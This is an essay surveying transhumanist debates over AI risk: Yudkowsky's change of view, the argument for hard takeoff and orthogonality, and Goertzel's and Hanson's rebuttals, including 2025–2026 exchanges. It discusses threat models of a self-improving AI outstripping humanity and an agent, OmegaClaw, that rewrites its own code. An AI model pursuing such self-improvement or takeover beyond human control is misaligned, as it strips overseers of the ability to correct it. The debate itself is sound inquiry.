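# Transhumanists and singularitarians who rejected the special case for AI danger

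## The shared outlook and the exception made for AI

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. The organised movement took shape in the late 1980s around Max More, a British-born philosopher who co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute a few years later. His libertarian-leaning circle called themselves Extropians and held many of their debates on an electronic mailing list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known person warning about the danger of AI, joined the list as a teenager. In *Nanotechnology* (1996), a letter to a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, he introduced the Extropians as "transhuman technology advocates" and complained that they had debated whether to contact the man but never did. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a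 writer who considers himself a transhumanist, calls the list the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism.

*The Singularity Is Far*, a sceptical blog post, lists what such people looked forward to: molecular robots, superintelligent machines, brains uploaded to computers, and eternal life. Uploading means copying the structure of a particular brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. Many also favoured cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed at book length about AI in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), but its postscript has a chapter by Hanson entitled "We Agree: Get Froze".

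The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the best-known prediction of superhuman machines. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge 1993), he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He also asked whether people could avoid this or, if not, steer events so that they survived. The inventor Ray Kurzweil offered a friendlier version with a later date. Soft Machines' *Coming soon (or not)* quotes his forecast of an "intimate merger" between humans and their technology, with the Singularity arriving in 2045. Singularitarians expect smarter-than-human intelligence to transform the world and want to help bring it about. Yudkowsky was among the keenest of them in the late 1990s.

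### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky told the story in a series of autobiographical essays, now on the website Read the Sequences. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he describes growing up seeing scientists and engineers as heroes and their regulators as villains, a view he never entirely gave up. The same essay cites an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents about 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying useful medicines. According to another of these essays, he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996, in which machines able to improve themselves rapidly become smarter, and immediately decided to spend his life creating one.

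Yudkowsky saw little need for safeguards. In the December 1996 post *Re: Singularity-worship*, he assured readers that superhuman "Powers will be ethical" and warned that built-in rules like the "Laws of Robotics" could backfire. A year later he had an argument for building superintelligence as fast as possible, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Suppose life has meaning with probability *p*. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so the expected value of an action *a* is *p* × *V*(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × 0, where *V*(*a*) is the action's value if life has meaning. The second term is zero for every action, so one should act as though life has meaning. Since humans have failed to discover what that meaning is, one should build a superintelligence to find out. By this argument, anyone who objects that the machine might wipe out humanity is claiming either that extinction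 is right, or that nothing is right, in which case the objection has no force.

Yudkowsky later found many faults in this reasoning. The worst was his unnoticed assumption that a chain of logic able to compel any mind would be the same thing people mean by "right". If no such chain exists, a superintelligence can be perfectly logical and still be indifferent to everyone. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a mailing-list post from September 1998, had already accepted that "simple efficiency" might require the erasure of humanity, but recommended the same course of action anyway. Yudkowsky himself was first alarmed by nanotechnology, in 1997 or 1998. Fellow enthusiasts were insisting that defence against molecular weapons would be easy. He thought they were wrong, and he realised for the first time that humanity could die out. He concluded that AI had to come sooner, before nanotechnology.

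In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records its stated mission as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The organisation, now called MIRI, says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The two descriptions are compatible because "Friendly" meant little at first. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* Yudkowsky traces the idea to a small worry he had in 2000 that some people, presumably including Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. The AI would therefore need a fallback morality, and someone would have to work out how to write one.

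In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the design features he thought a benevolent AI would require. He then regarded this work as insurance. He thought that anyone unsure whether a design was Friendly should choose another that was, but he did not yet believe that a superintelligence could really devote the universe to something worthless. In an early announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he still gave the institute's long-term purpose as implementing the Singularity directly, and he also planned to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects.

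Yudkowsky made one of these early visits to Ben Goertzel, a researcher who was then trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle the range of intellectual tasks humans can. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky came to his New York company in 2000 to persuade the staff to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. Goertzel says that on the same trip Yudkowsky also showed him a programming language he was developing to create AGI. Goertzel treats this as a contradiction that Yudkowsky has never resolved. Yudkowsky dates his own decision to stop to about two years later, though he admits he is unsure of the order of events.

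*My Naturalistic Awakening* traces the turn, in late 2002, to a science-fiction story Yudkowsky was writing about a device that forced chosen outcomes to occur without any thought. He compared the device with human intelligence and natural selection and saw each as an optimisation process, which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". An AI of this kind needs a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function, which is a rule that scores the outcomes. With a different rule, the same AI would steer towards different outcomes, and nothing in its machinery would pull it towards what humans care about. He concluded that his 1997 design, so far as it was coherent, would have killed everyone and filled the space it could reach with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

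Yudkowsky now thought that the only defensible policy was to build nothing until one knew it was safe. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he also gave up an argument he had once used, that a project which pauses for safety will lose to one that does not. Being the best available project would not help if the best was still not good enough. When he posted the essay on the blog Overcoming Bias in September 2008, the AI researcher Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, summarized the position in a comment as solving Friendliness first and only then building a powerful AGI. Legg thought the plan risky because solving Friendliness would probably take longer than it would take someone else to build a powerful AGI. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was AGI research with the unstable designs ruled out, not a separate module.

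The Singularity Institute was still an organisation of transhumanists. Goertzel served for a time as its head of research. The encyclopedia entry *Singularity Institute* (2011) lists Kurzweil as a director and, among its advisers, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey and the investor Peter Thiel. The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for branding reasons. MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University had bought its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and that the two organisations had agreed to end the confusion between them. The new name also suited a shift towards technical research. MIRI's leaders now hold that the default outcome of smarter-than-human AI is human extinction and that the only reasonable response is to stop development until someone has solved the problem.

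### The argument for the exception

The AI exception is the view that people should welcome nearly all new technology but treat advanced AI as a special danger, to be held back or made safe first.

1. AI will become far more capable than people.
2. The change may be sudden, and it may happen inside a single project.
3. Most of the goals an AI could have leave no room for human welfare.
4. Once such an AI exists, nobody can correct the mistake.
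5. Therefore people must solve the safety problem before they build the machine.

Yudkowsky argued for each step in an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. On the first, he said that signals in the human brain travel at about a millionth of the speed of light, and that returns in computer chess did not diminish once programs passed the human level. He saw no reason to think that evolution had stopped near an upper limit.

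The claim that AI would advance suddenly rests on a feedback loop. Suppose an improvement of size *d* makes an AI clever enough to find a further improvement of size *k* × *d*, and so on. If *k* stays below 1, the gains level off at a finite total, *d*/(1 − *k*). While *k* stays above 1, each improvement is larger than the last. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in hours, days or weeks. The growth need not occur within a single AI, since a whole economy of firms trading improvements could also have a *k* above 1. "Foom", or a local intelligence explosion, is the stronger claim that one AI project improves itself until it outstrips the rest of the world combined.

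The step about goals starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky's standard example is a paperclip maximiser, an AI that ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips in them. In his view such a machine makes no error of reasoning, because it is answering a different question from the one people ask when they wonder what they should do. But orthogonality establishes only that such minds are possible. To conclude that they are a danger, one must add that only a tiny fraction of possible goals would spare humanity, and that builders without a proper theory are unlikely to land on one of them. This is the reason for Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed from the start so that its goals stay beneficial to humans as it improves itself. "Friendly" describes the machine's goals and conduct,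 not its power. When Hanson used "unfriendly" in 2008 for a competitor that dominates all the others, Yudkowsky objected that a mind stronger than everyone else could still be Friendly.

On correction, he argued that bargaining works only between parties who need something from each other, so a machine able to take people apart for their atoms would gain nothing by cooperating with them. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the Institute's case more briefly in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*: an AGI will maximise some utility function, humans will be unable to stop it, and so the function had better suit them. That summary omits speed, which matters because a slow and widely shared rise would give people time to notice a bad design and fix it.

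None of this made Yudkowsky cautious about technology or markets in general. He told Horgan that, if he had power, he would make hiring someone as easy as it was in 1900 and remove obstacles to building houses. According to a note quoted in a comment under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, want humanity to enhance its own intelligence, perhaps by uploading, and leave the alignment of AI to the smarter people who result. This plan keeps nearly all of the old transhumanist programme but changes the order of events.

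### Where the critics break off

Yudkowsky acknowledged in the same interview that his worry would be needless if no intelligence explosion occurred, if the methods that control weak AIs also worked on strong ones, or if every sufficiently advanced mind turned out to be nice. The transhumanist critics argue some of these points and add others.

- Hanson, in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, denied that one project could outrun the world (step 2).
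- Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, so that no separate race of AIs pulls away from them (steps 1 and 2).
- Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, doubts the suddenness, because each gain in intelligence may be harder to find than the last (step 2).
- Goertzel, in a 2010 blog post against what he called the "Scary Idea", objected that nobody will pick an AI's goals at random (step 3).
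- Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist writer, regard AIs as humanity's descendants, or "mind children", and so question human welfare as the only measure (step 3).
- David Brin, a physicist and novelist, relies on rival AIs, bound by law, to catch one another's misdeeds (step 4).
- More and other Extropians reject the conclusion itself, and quarrelled with Yudkowsky on the mailing list over putting Friendly AI first (step 5).

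Few of them think the danger is zero. Goertzel agrees that nobody can be certain AGI will not cause extinction, but he objects to concluding from this that extinction is nearly certain. Hanson grants that some past innovations let one competitor defeat all the others, and cites the form of life that seems to have eliminated all others on Earth. The two sides met again online in January 2026, in the discussion that Mindplex reported. Max More emphasised the risk of not having AGI, since everyone alive is dying of ageing and AGI might help. Other participants favoured several layers of imperfect safeguards, as one might for any hazardous technology. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it.

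## Goertzel's case against the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel was still an adviser to the Singularity Institute when he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel 2010), his case against its central belief. The blog post appeared on 29 October 2010, and the think tank IEET also carried it. In it, Goertzel writes that in 2008 the Institute and his company, Novamente, jointly provided seed money for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that grew out of Novamente's software. He became the Institute's Director of Research, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The relationship weakened when Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as head of the Institute, and Goertzel gave up the title after the Institute decided that OpenCog lay outside its focus. He later recalled holding the post in the "early aughts", but this is probably a slip, since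 his 2010 account ties it to OpenCog.

Blog readers, not the Institute's staff, provoked the post. After Goertzel wrote about his current AGI work, people who had absorbed the Institute's ideas filled the comments with claims that building AGI without a proof of Friendliness was equivalent to killing everyone. They hoped that OpenCog would fail. One told him that anyone who went ahead without being completely sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust".

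He used the name "Scary Idea" for the belief behind these comments, that building advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity, but did not accept that this was likely. He thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrower kinds of AI could also wipe out humanity.

### Four premises

Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear argument for the Scary Idea anywhere, so he pieced one together from four premises. He granted that the conclusion made sense for anyone who accepted the premises, then answered each one separately.

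The argument for the Scary Idea starts from the claim that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. Goertzel found this "reasonably plausible" but was not convinced. He thought that a mind with enough real-world intelligence might feel connected to other beings and so be less inclined to crush them, though he was no more certain of this than of the opposite.

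The next claim is that human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly drift towards values with little room for people. Goertzel thought human value was fairly robust, since it has changed throughout history and already takes many forms, and he expected it to keep changing alongside AGI. In a long discussion of his post on the site LessWrong, one reader replied that these changes took generations because people are reluctant to alter their values, whereas an AGI might change within weeks. A second reader thought Goertzel had misdescribed the worry. This reader saw the main difficulty as getting roughly human values into a machine in the first place, and thought programmers who underestimated it would settle for something crude. The history of changing values doesn't help with that difficulty, because parents and teachers have always worked with children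 who already had human brains.

The argument also depends on a hard takeoff being fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and on humans having little hope of stopping it. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely until a system had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual, so people would see the danger approaching.

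The argument's final premise is that a takeoff will probably be fatal unless it begins from a provably Friendly design. Goertzel had no strong sense of how likely this was. He suspected that the probability depended on many features of the AGI, which researchers would identify by experimenting with early systems.

Goertzel mostly answers questions about takeoff by admitting that he does not know. This undermines confident predictions of doom without justifying confidence that humanity would survive.

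### Why he thought proof was out of reach

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could meet the Institute's standard of safety. He argued that a mathematical proof applies to the real world only through assumptions, so "provably safe" can mean at most that safety follows from assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. Some of those assumptions concern physics, because a computer is a physical object, and a proof about its behaviour could become irrelevant the next time physicists revised their theories. In a deliberately outlandish example, he added that no proof can rule out aliens who are waiting for humans to reach an IQ of 333 before swooping down to eat them.

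Even if researchers could prove that a design would always pursue a goal *G*, they would also have to specify a *G* that captured what people mean by "safety". Goertzel thought human values were too fuzzy and changeable to specify so precisely, and that people know them mostly through empathy and experience. Yudkowsky had suggested Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Goertzel considered this good science fiction but wholly infeasible. He proposed an alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, but admitted that it was not neatly formalised and might not work. He expected people to pass on values to an AGI mainly by living and working with it, and the results of that would be hard to guarantee.

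His third objection was about computing power. Goertzel had sketched a design called GOLEM, a superintelligent system that would rewrite itself radically but might still keep its original goals. He claimed that it came closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public, but it needed too much computing power to be built in the near future. He strongly suspected that this problem was not specific to GOLEM, and that any mind able to reach high intelligence on limited hardware would have to be partly unpredictable. He said that neuroscience and his own design work both suggested this, but he offered no demonstration.

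If Goertzel was right, the Institute was waiting for a proof of safety that could never come, and a rule against building AGI without one would be a permanent ban. But being unable to prove a machine safe does not make it any safer. Someone who accepted both his doubts about proof and the four premises would conclude that nobody should build AGI. His remarks that human values are fuzzy also help the other side, because builders are likely to get a goal wrong when it is hard to specify.

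A LessWrong reader took a position between the two, arguing that a complete proof was probably infeasible and that a proof that complex would be as likely to contain errors as the program itself. But the reader saw many degrees of care between waiting for a proof and hoping for the best, and placed AI researchers of the time, who published everything and took no precautions, at the careless end.

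### Building first and deciding later

Instead of a proof, Goertzel proposed a sequence of steps. Researchers would first build modest systems such as artificial toddlers, laboratory assistants, video-game characters and robot maids. They would study how these systems thought and how ethically they behaved, then use the results to develop a theory of AGI intelligence and ethics. Humanity would then choose collectively what to do next. It might build a superhuman AI capable of a hard takeoff, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep AGI and other technologies from going wrong.

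The experiments are themselves risky. One LessWrong reader compared AGI with ordinary software, in which the parts nobody has specifically tested nearly always contain bugs. In a self-improving AGI, the untested parts might include whatever is supposed to stop it from killing people. Goertzel could reply that the early systems would be too weak for such a bug to matter, but that depends on his belief that progress to human-level AI will be gradual and visible.

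Goertzel saw a danger in his own plan. Malicious people might take the early AGIs and misuse them, or rush to build a superhuman one that then did harm of its own accord. He insisted that these risks were different from the Scary Idea. Misuse is different, but the second risk is very close to what the Institute feared, differing only in who builds the machine.

Goertzel discussed the Nanny again in an exchange of letters with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, published as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012). Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon had written that building a Nanny would probably require a way to make an AI keep its goals while it rewrote itself. If so, a Nanny could not give researchers more time to solve that problem, because they would have to solve it before they could build one. Goertzel replied that an AI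 could be well above human intelligence without being designed for radical self-modification.

Muehlhauser doubted that such an AI would stay as its builders left it. He accepted the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs will want to improve themselves, because greater ability helps with almost any final goal. Goertzel thought the argument worked only for a population of separate AIs competing for resources. A reader of the dialogue replied that competition was unnecessary, because a single AI can foresee that a smarter version of itself would achieve more of its goal. The reader seems to be right about this, which leaves Goertzel with the deeper objection that no real mind pursues its goals so single-mindedly.

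He and Muehlhauser debated this using the example of a superintelligence whose goal was to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser expected it to keep its goal, because giving it up would mean fewer Mickey Mouses. Goertzel suspected that such a machine was impossible. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a great deal of computation, so a real mind must leave much of its behaviour to implicit processes that interact with its surroundings. These processes may cause its goals to change. He thought that an intelligent system free to revise its goals based on experience would be very unlikely to end up with this one. He conceded that he had no rigorous argument, but complained that the Institute had none for the opposite view.

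### Random minds and "better safe than sorry"

In the same dialogue Goertzel recalled a 2010 class at Rutgers University where Salamon was a guest lecturer. By his account, she told the students that a superhuman AGI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its makers based it carefully on an explicit theory of Friendliness. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random from the space of possible minds had effectively no chance of being Friendly. He answered that nobody proposed to build a random mind, and that he proposed one with a broadly human-like architecture and Friendly-looking goals, which people would carefully raise and bring into society. Salamon then made the weaker claim that the risk was at least not zero and the stakes justified great caution. Goertzel said he had gone through much the same conversation with five other people at or around the Institute, including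 Yudkowsky.

His reply defeats the argument from random minds as he reports it. The proportion of all possible minds that are Friendly is little evidence of the proportion among minds that people try to make Friendly. To restore the argument, the Institute needed to show that well-meaning builders would still fail, for instance because goals that look Friendly in a weak system become something else in a strong one. One LessWrong reader observed that if Goertzel expected his AGI to settle on the right goals before a takeoff fixed them permanently, he was working on Friendly AI himself. In that case, the reader said, the two sides disagreed only about whether his method would succeed.

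Goertzel asked the Institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, give a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied that the view was common at the Institute but that "a clear, formal argument for it has never been published", at least to his satisfaction. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after trying to formalise it. He and Salamon had already published a milder claim, which Goertzel called nearly obvious, that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything people value.

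Goertzel treated his opponents' retreat to "better safe than sorry" as a platitude, which was a fair complaint about how they argued. But the range between a merely nonzero risk of extinction and near-certainty is wide, and most of it is alarming. If the chance of extinction were one in ten, the Scary Idea as he defined it would be false, but there would still be a strong reason to stop.

A LessWrong reader calculated the expected value of going ahead with AGI, assigning 1 unit to success, −1,000,000 to human extinction, and 0 to stopping to work on Friendliness. If the probability of extinction is *p*, the expected value is (1 − *p*) − 1,000,000*p*, which is negative whenever *p* is above roughly one in a million. The reader gave the Scary Idea only a 1% chance of being right and assumed that, if it was right, extinction had only a 1% chance of following. The expected value is still about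 −99, because *p* is 0.0001. Goertzel had written that showing something scary to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely, but with these stakes even a small probability may be enough to justify stopping.

The weak spot in this calculation is its assumption that people who hold back from AGI face no risk of extinction. Goertzel suspected that unaided humans might be unable to handle the other technologies they were developing, and that AGI was their best hope of surviving the century. He was also sure that the human race would not halt its progress voluntarily. If people without AGI face a probability *q* of extinction from other causes, going ahead improves the chance of survival only if *p* is smaller than *q*. The enormous penalty for extinction no longer settles the matter, because it applies to both choices. Goertzel also counted the people who die while they wait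 for AGI to cure them. But he had estimated neither *p* nor *q*. Not knowing the odds of a fatal takeoff did not show that they were lower than the odds of disaster without AGI, as his case for going ahead required.

Goertzel also claimed in 2010 that most knowledgeable futurists who had close contact with the Institute's view rejected the Scary Idea, and he named Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil. Hanson and Kurzweil do fit the description, since neither expects a single AI project to leave the rest of humanity behind.

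Bostrom is the doubtful name among those said to reject the Scary Idea. When a LessWrong reader asked for a reference, another offered his paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which he warns against assuming that artificial minds would resemble human ones. A third objected that a call for caution did not show whether Bostrom thought extinction likely. Nobody in that exchange quoted him rejecting the Scary Idea. Goertzel himself added to the doubt in 2025, when he called Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* an "influential anti-AGI work" and said Yudkowsky had aired all of its ideas earlier and more thoroughly.

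### The 2025 essay and the 2026 debate

In 2025, Goertzel replied to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that year. He thought that neither their argument nor the core of his reply was new. He repeated that developers will draw AGIs from a very biased selection of possible minds, not at random, and that these machines will start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

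A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that the book makes a narrower claim than Goertzel suggested. Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, which "grow" a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs look right. Nobody writes the goals in, so a developer may train for a Friendly system without knowing which goals the training has produced. Goertzel's point about random minds does not answer this objection. An answer would also require that training can instil values reliably, and he saw a hint of that in how developers already influence the behaviour of language models. He also thinks that such models lack the architecture for human-level AGI. He is building a different kind of system, Hyperon, partly because he wants an AGI better able to reflect on itself and act morally. To that extent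 he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that how an AGI is built matters a great deal.

The essay puts far more weight on who owns AGI than the 2010 post did. Through SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance, Goertzel develops networks on which an AGI could run across many people's machines with no central owner. He argues that a system with thousands or millions of contributors is less likely to take on the narrow, destructive goals that pessimists fear, just as open-source software is often safer than closed software. He also thinks alarm about AGI could do harm by driving the work underground to the least scrupulous developers or leading governments to hand control to a small elite.

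In 2026 he defended these views on Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*, in an episode titled *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (Shapira). He agreed at once that a superintelligence could kill everyone, and added that a much weaker AI could too if someone connected it to a country's weapons. Asked for his probability of doom, he gave π percent, as a joke about how useless such figures are. Shapira then asked, in effect, about *q*. If civilisation had an 80% chance of destroying itself anyway, a gamble on AGI might make sense, but a 10% chance would favour more caution. Goertzel said that he could not give a believable number and that having one would not change what he did.

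He had moved well away from his 2010 agnosticism about takeoff. He now expected a human-level AGI to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months, mostly by rewriting its own software, and far more capable in another year or two. He thought it could happen faster, and gave six months rather than a week only because the AGI might be cautious about altering itself, as a person would be about operating on his own brain. This is still slower than a hard takeoff, but it leaves humanity very little time for the collective decision he had planned for. Researchers would have to learn most of what they could from early systems before AGI reached the human level.

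He had also spent much of the previous year on the mathematics of whether an AI keeps its goals when it modifies itself. He told Shapira he had a reasonably rigorous argument that an AGI will probably stay compassionate if it is already compassionate, has the right architecture and is well above human level. Such a system has the resources to simulate the effects of a change before making it. He could not extend the result to a system barely at human level, which cannot model itself so well, or convince himself that an AGI that started out nasty would become kind as it grew. His theory therefore has a gap between human-level AGI and superintelligence, the stage he considers most dangerous.

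Goertzel's own experiments show the problem on a small scale. His team has built OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with a symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code during a conversation. It has sometimes disabled itself, or misunderstood what a user wanted and done the wrong thing. The team responded by having the agent test changes on a copy of itself first. This follows the programme Goertzel set out in 2010, which was to find and fix faults in systems too weak to be dangerous. But OmegaClaw did not yet have the system of benevolent goals that he plans to give it, so these trials provide little evidence about whether such goals would last.

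Goertzel called the orthogonality thesis a "very dishonest and misleading idea", but his disagreement with it was limited. Shapira separated three questions: whether a highly intelligent mind with repugnant values is possible, whether such minds are common among all possible minds, and whether people will build one. Goertzel answered that such a mind was probably possible, that he was unsure about the second question, and that only the third mattered. His answer to the third depended on the builders. He compared making a benevolent AGI to raising a kind child and thought it no harder than other major feats of engineering if someone supplied the money and effort. He said the leading companies and governments were not supplying them because they were pursuing profit and military advantage.

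This is why his case now relies so heavily on decentralisation. In the years between human-level AGI and superintelligence, he would rather see many groups in every country with their own AGIs than three heads of state with one each. Later, he expects the AIs to share their thoughts so freely that they become a "mindplex", something between a society and a single mind. He expects them to cooperate because cooperation solves more problems than conflict does. Shapira could not see how power would stay balanced if so many people had so much of it. Goertzel granted that a mindplex could be malevolent if its members were, so spreading AGI widely does not remove the need to give each one decent values. It also makes it easier for malicious people to get hold of early AGIs, a danger that in 2010 had worried him more than a hard takeoff. And once an AGI runs on a network that nobody controls, it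 is hard to see who could carry out the pause he had kept as an option.

Earlier in the debate Shapira had asked Goertzel to imagine a dial that would halve the time every research group needed for its next breakthrough. Goertzel said he would turn it up, because he believed his group would reach AGI before the large companies and the Chinese government, and doubling everyone's speed would preserve its lead. If he is wrong about that lead, turning up the dial would help the developers he trusts least reach AGI sooner.

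## Hanson's case against a local intelligence explosion

Goertzel and Yudkowsky both think it matters a great deal which group first builds a human-level AGI. Robin Hanson thinks it matters less, because he does not expect the first group to leave everyone else behind. He teaches at George Mason University and earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher. In 2008 he and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where most of their debate took place late that year.

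By Hanson's account of 18 November, he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. They differed modestly over whether programmers would write the first such machine by hand or copy it from human brains. Their largest disagreement was about foom. Hanson thought a single hand-coded AI had less than a 1% chance of going foom, and he believed Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

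### The next growth mode

Hanson had predicted much faster economic growth long before the debate. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), he told the Extropians' mailing list that the world economy, which was doubling about every 15 years, might move within 50 years or so to a doubling time of between one month and four years. He sent the list a revised version in March 2000 in a message titled *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself* (Hanson 2000), where he said he was basically predicting a "singularity" in the next century.

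Both messages draw on *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998). It fits a model to 54 estimates of world product, the total value of what people produce, going back to two million BC. Earlier researchers had mostly studied population, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy credits Hanson as the first to study output over such a long period.

Hanson described history as a series of growth modes. Within a mode, output doubles at a fixed interval *T*, so it grows in proportion to 2^(*t*/*T*). To join an old mode with output *x* to a new one with output *y*, he used the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). When *a* is 1, this is the sum of the two outputs. A larger *a* makes the switch sharper, and an *a* close to zero makes it very slow. His best fit gave an *a* of 2.4 for the move from hunting to farming, two modes that competed for the same land and labour. It gave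 only 0.094 for the move from farming to industry, because those modes tended to help each other.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | not known |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

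The industrial doubling time in the table is shorter than the 15 years economists had observed because, in this model, the change from farming to industry was still under way.

If the next mode repeats one of these three speed-ups, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67 million-fold in a year, and one that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold. Hanson worked through a case in which the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when the growth rate is 6% above its previous level. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had between two million BC and 2040. He expected growth of this kind to reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

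Three speed-ups are a very small sample, and Hanson's other model, which adds four modes together, allows doubling times from about 18 days to four years. The predicted dates are even less reliable. If industry lasted through as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. When Hanson tested the method on data ending in 1900, his preferred model got the industrial doubling time almost exactly right but put the arrival of industry 40 years too late. He later softened the paper's wording. In the May 2000 version he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, but in the later text quoted in *A note on historical economic growth* he wrote only that it "could see" one. A researcher who had modelled the same history was more doubtful, and commented on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*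 that the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might offer no more insight than verbal debate.

Hanson thinks AI is the most likely cause of a new mode. In another 1998 paper he modelled an economy in which owners can turn computers into skilled labour by running "ems", his word for working computer emulations of particular human brains. Yudkowsky (2013) summarises the result in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as a world economy that doubles in a matter of months. Hanson therefore accepts much of what Singularitarians expect from AI, including the speed. But a growth rate for the whole world does not show how the gains will be divided.

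### Why one project should not outrun the rest

Hanson's post *Fund UberTool?* opened the debate on 12 November 2008 by describing an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can improve one another. The company plans to keep its main discoveries secret, use each improved tool to build better ones, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

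If UberTool started with a millionth of the world's productive capacity, it would need about 20 more doublings than the rest of the world to catch up. To do this in a month, it would have to double its capacity every day and a half, even if the rest of the world didn't grow.

Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart was the real person who came closest to UberTool. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and then led a skilled team that tried it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and more. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of the century years before others did, and his tools were unusually good at improving one another. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much.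 Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and these usually come from a big community of builders and users.

Hanson returned to the size of innovations in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. He said most innovation is not very "lumpy", his word for progress that comes in a few big jumps. In academic research, the most-cited papers receive a relatively small share of all citations, and the pattern is the same in every field. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. He accepted that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated leading human players at Go, was a lump, but he thought computing had produced similar lumps throughout the previous 70 years.

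This evidence makes foom unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Even if nearly all innovations are small, one exceptional discovery might be enough to cause it. Citations also measure how often researchers mention an idea, not how much more capable it makes a machine. Hanson told the interviewers that the probability of foom was above zero but lower than Yudkowsky and others believed.

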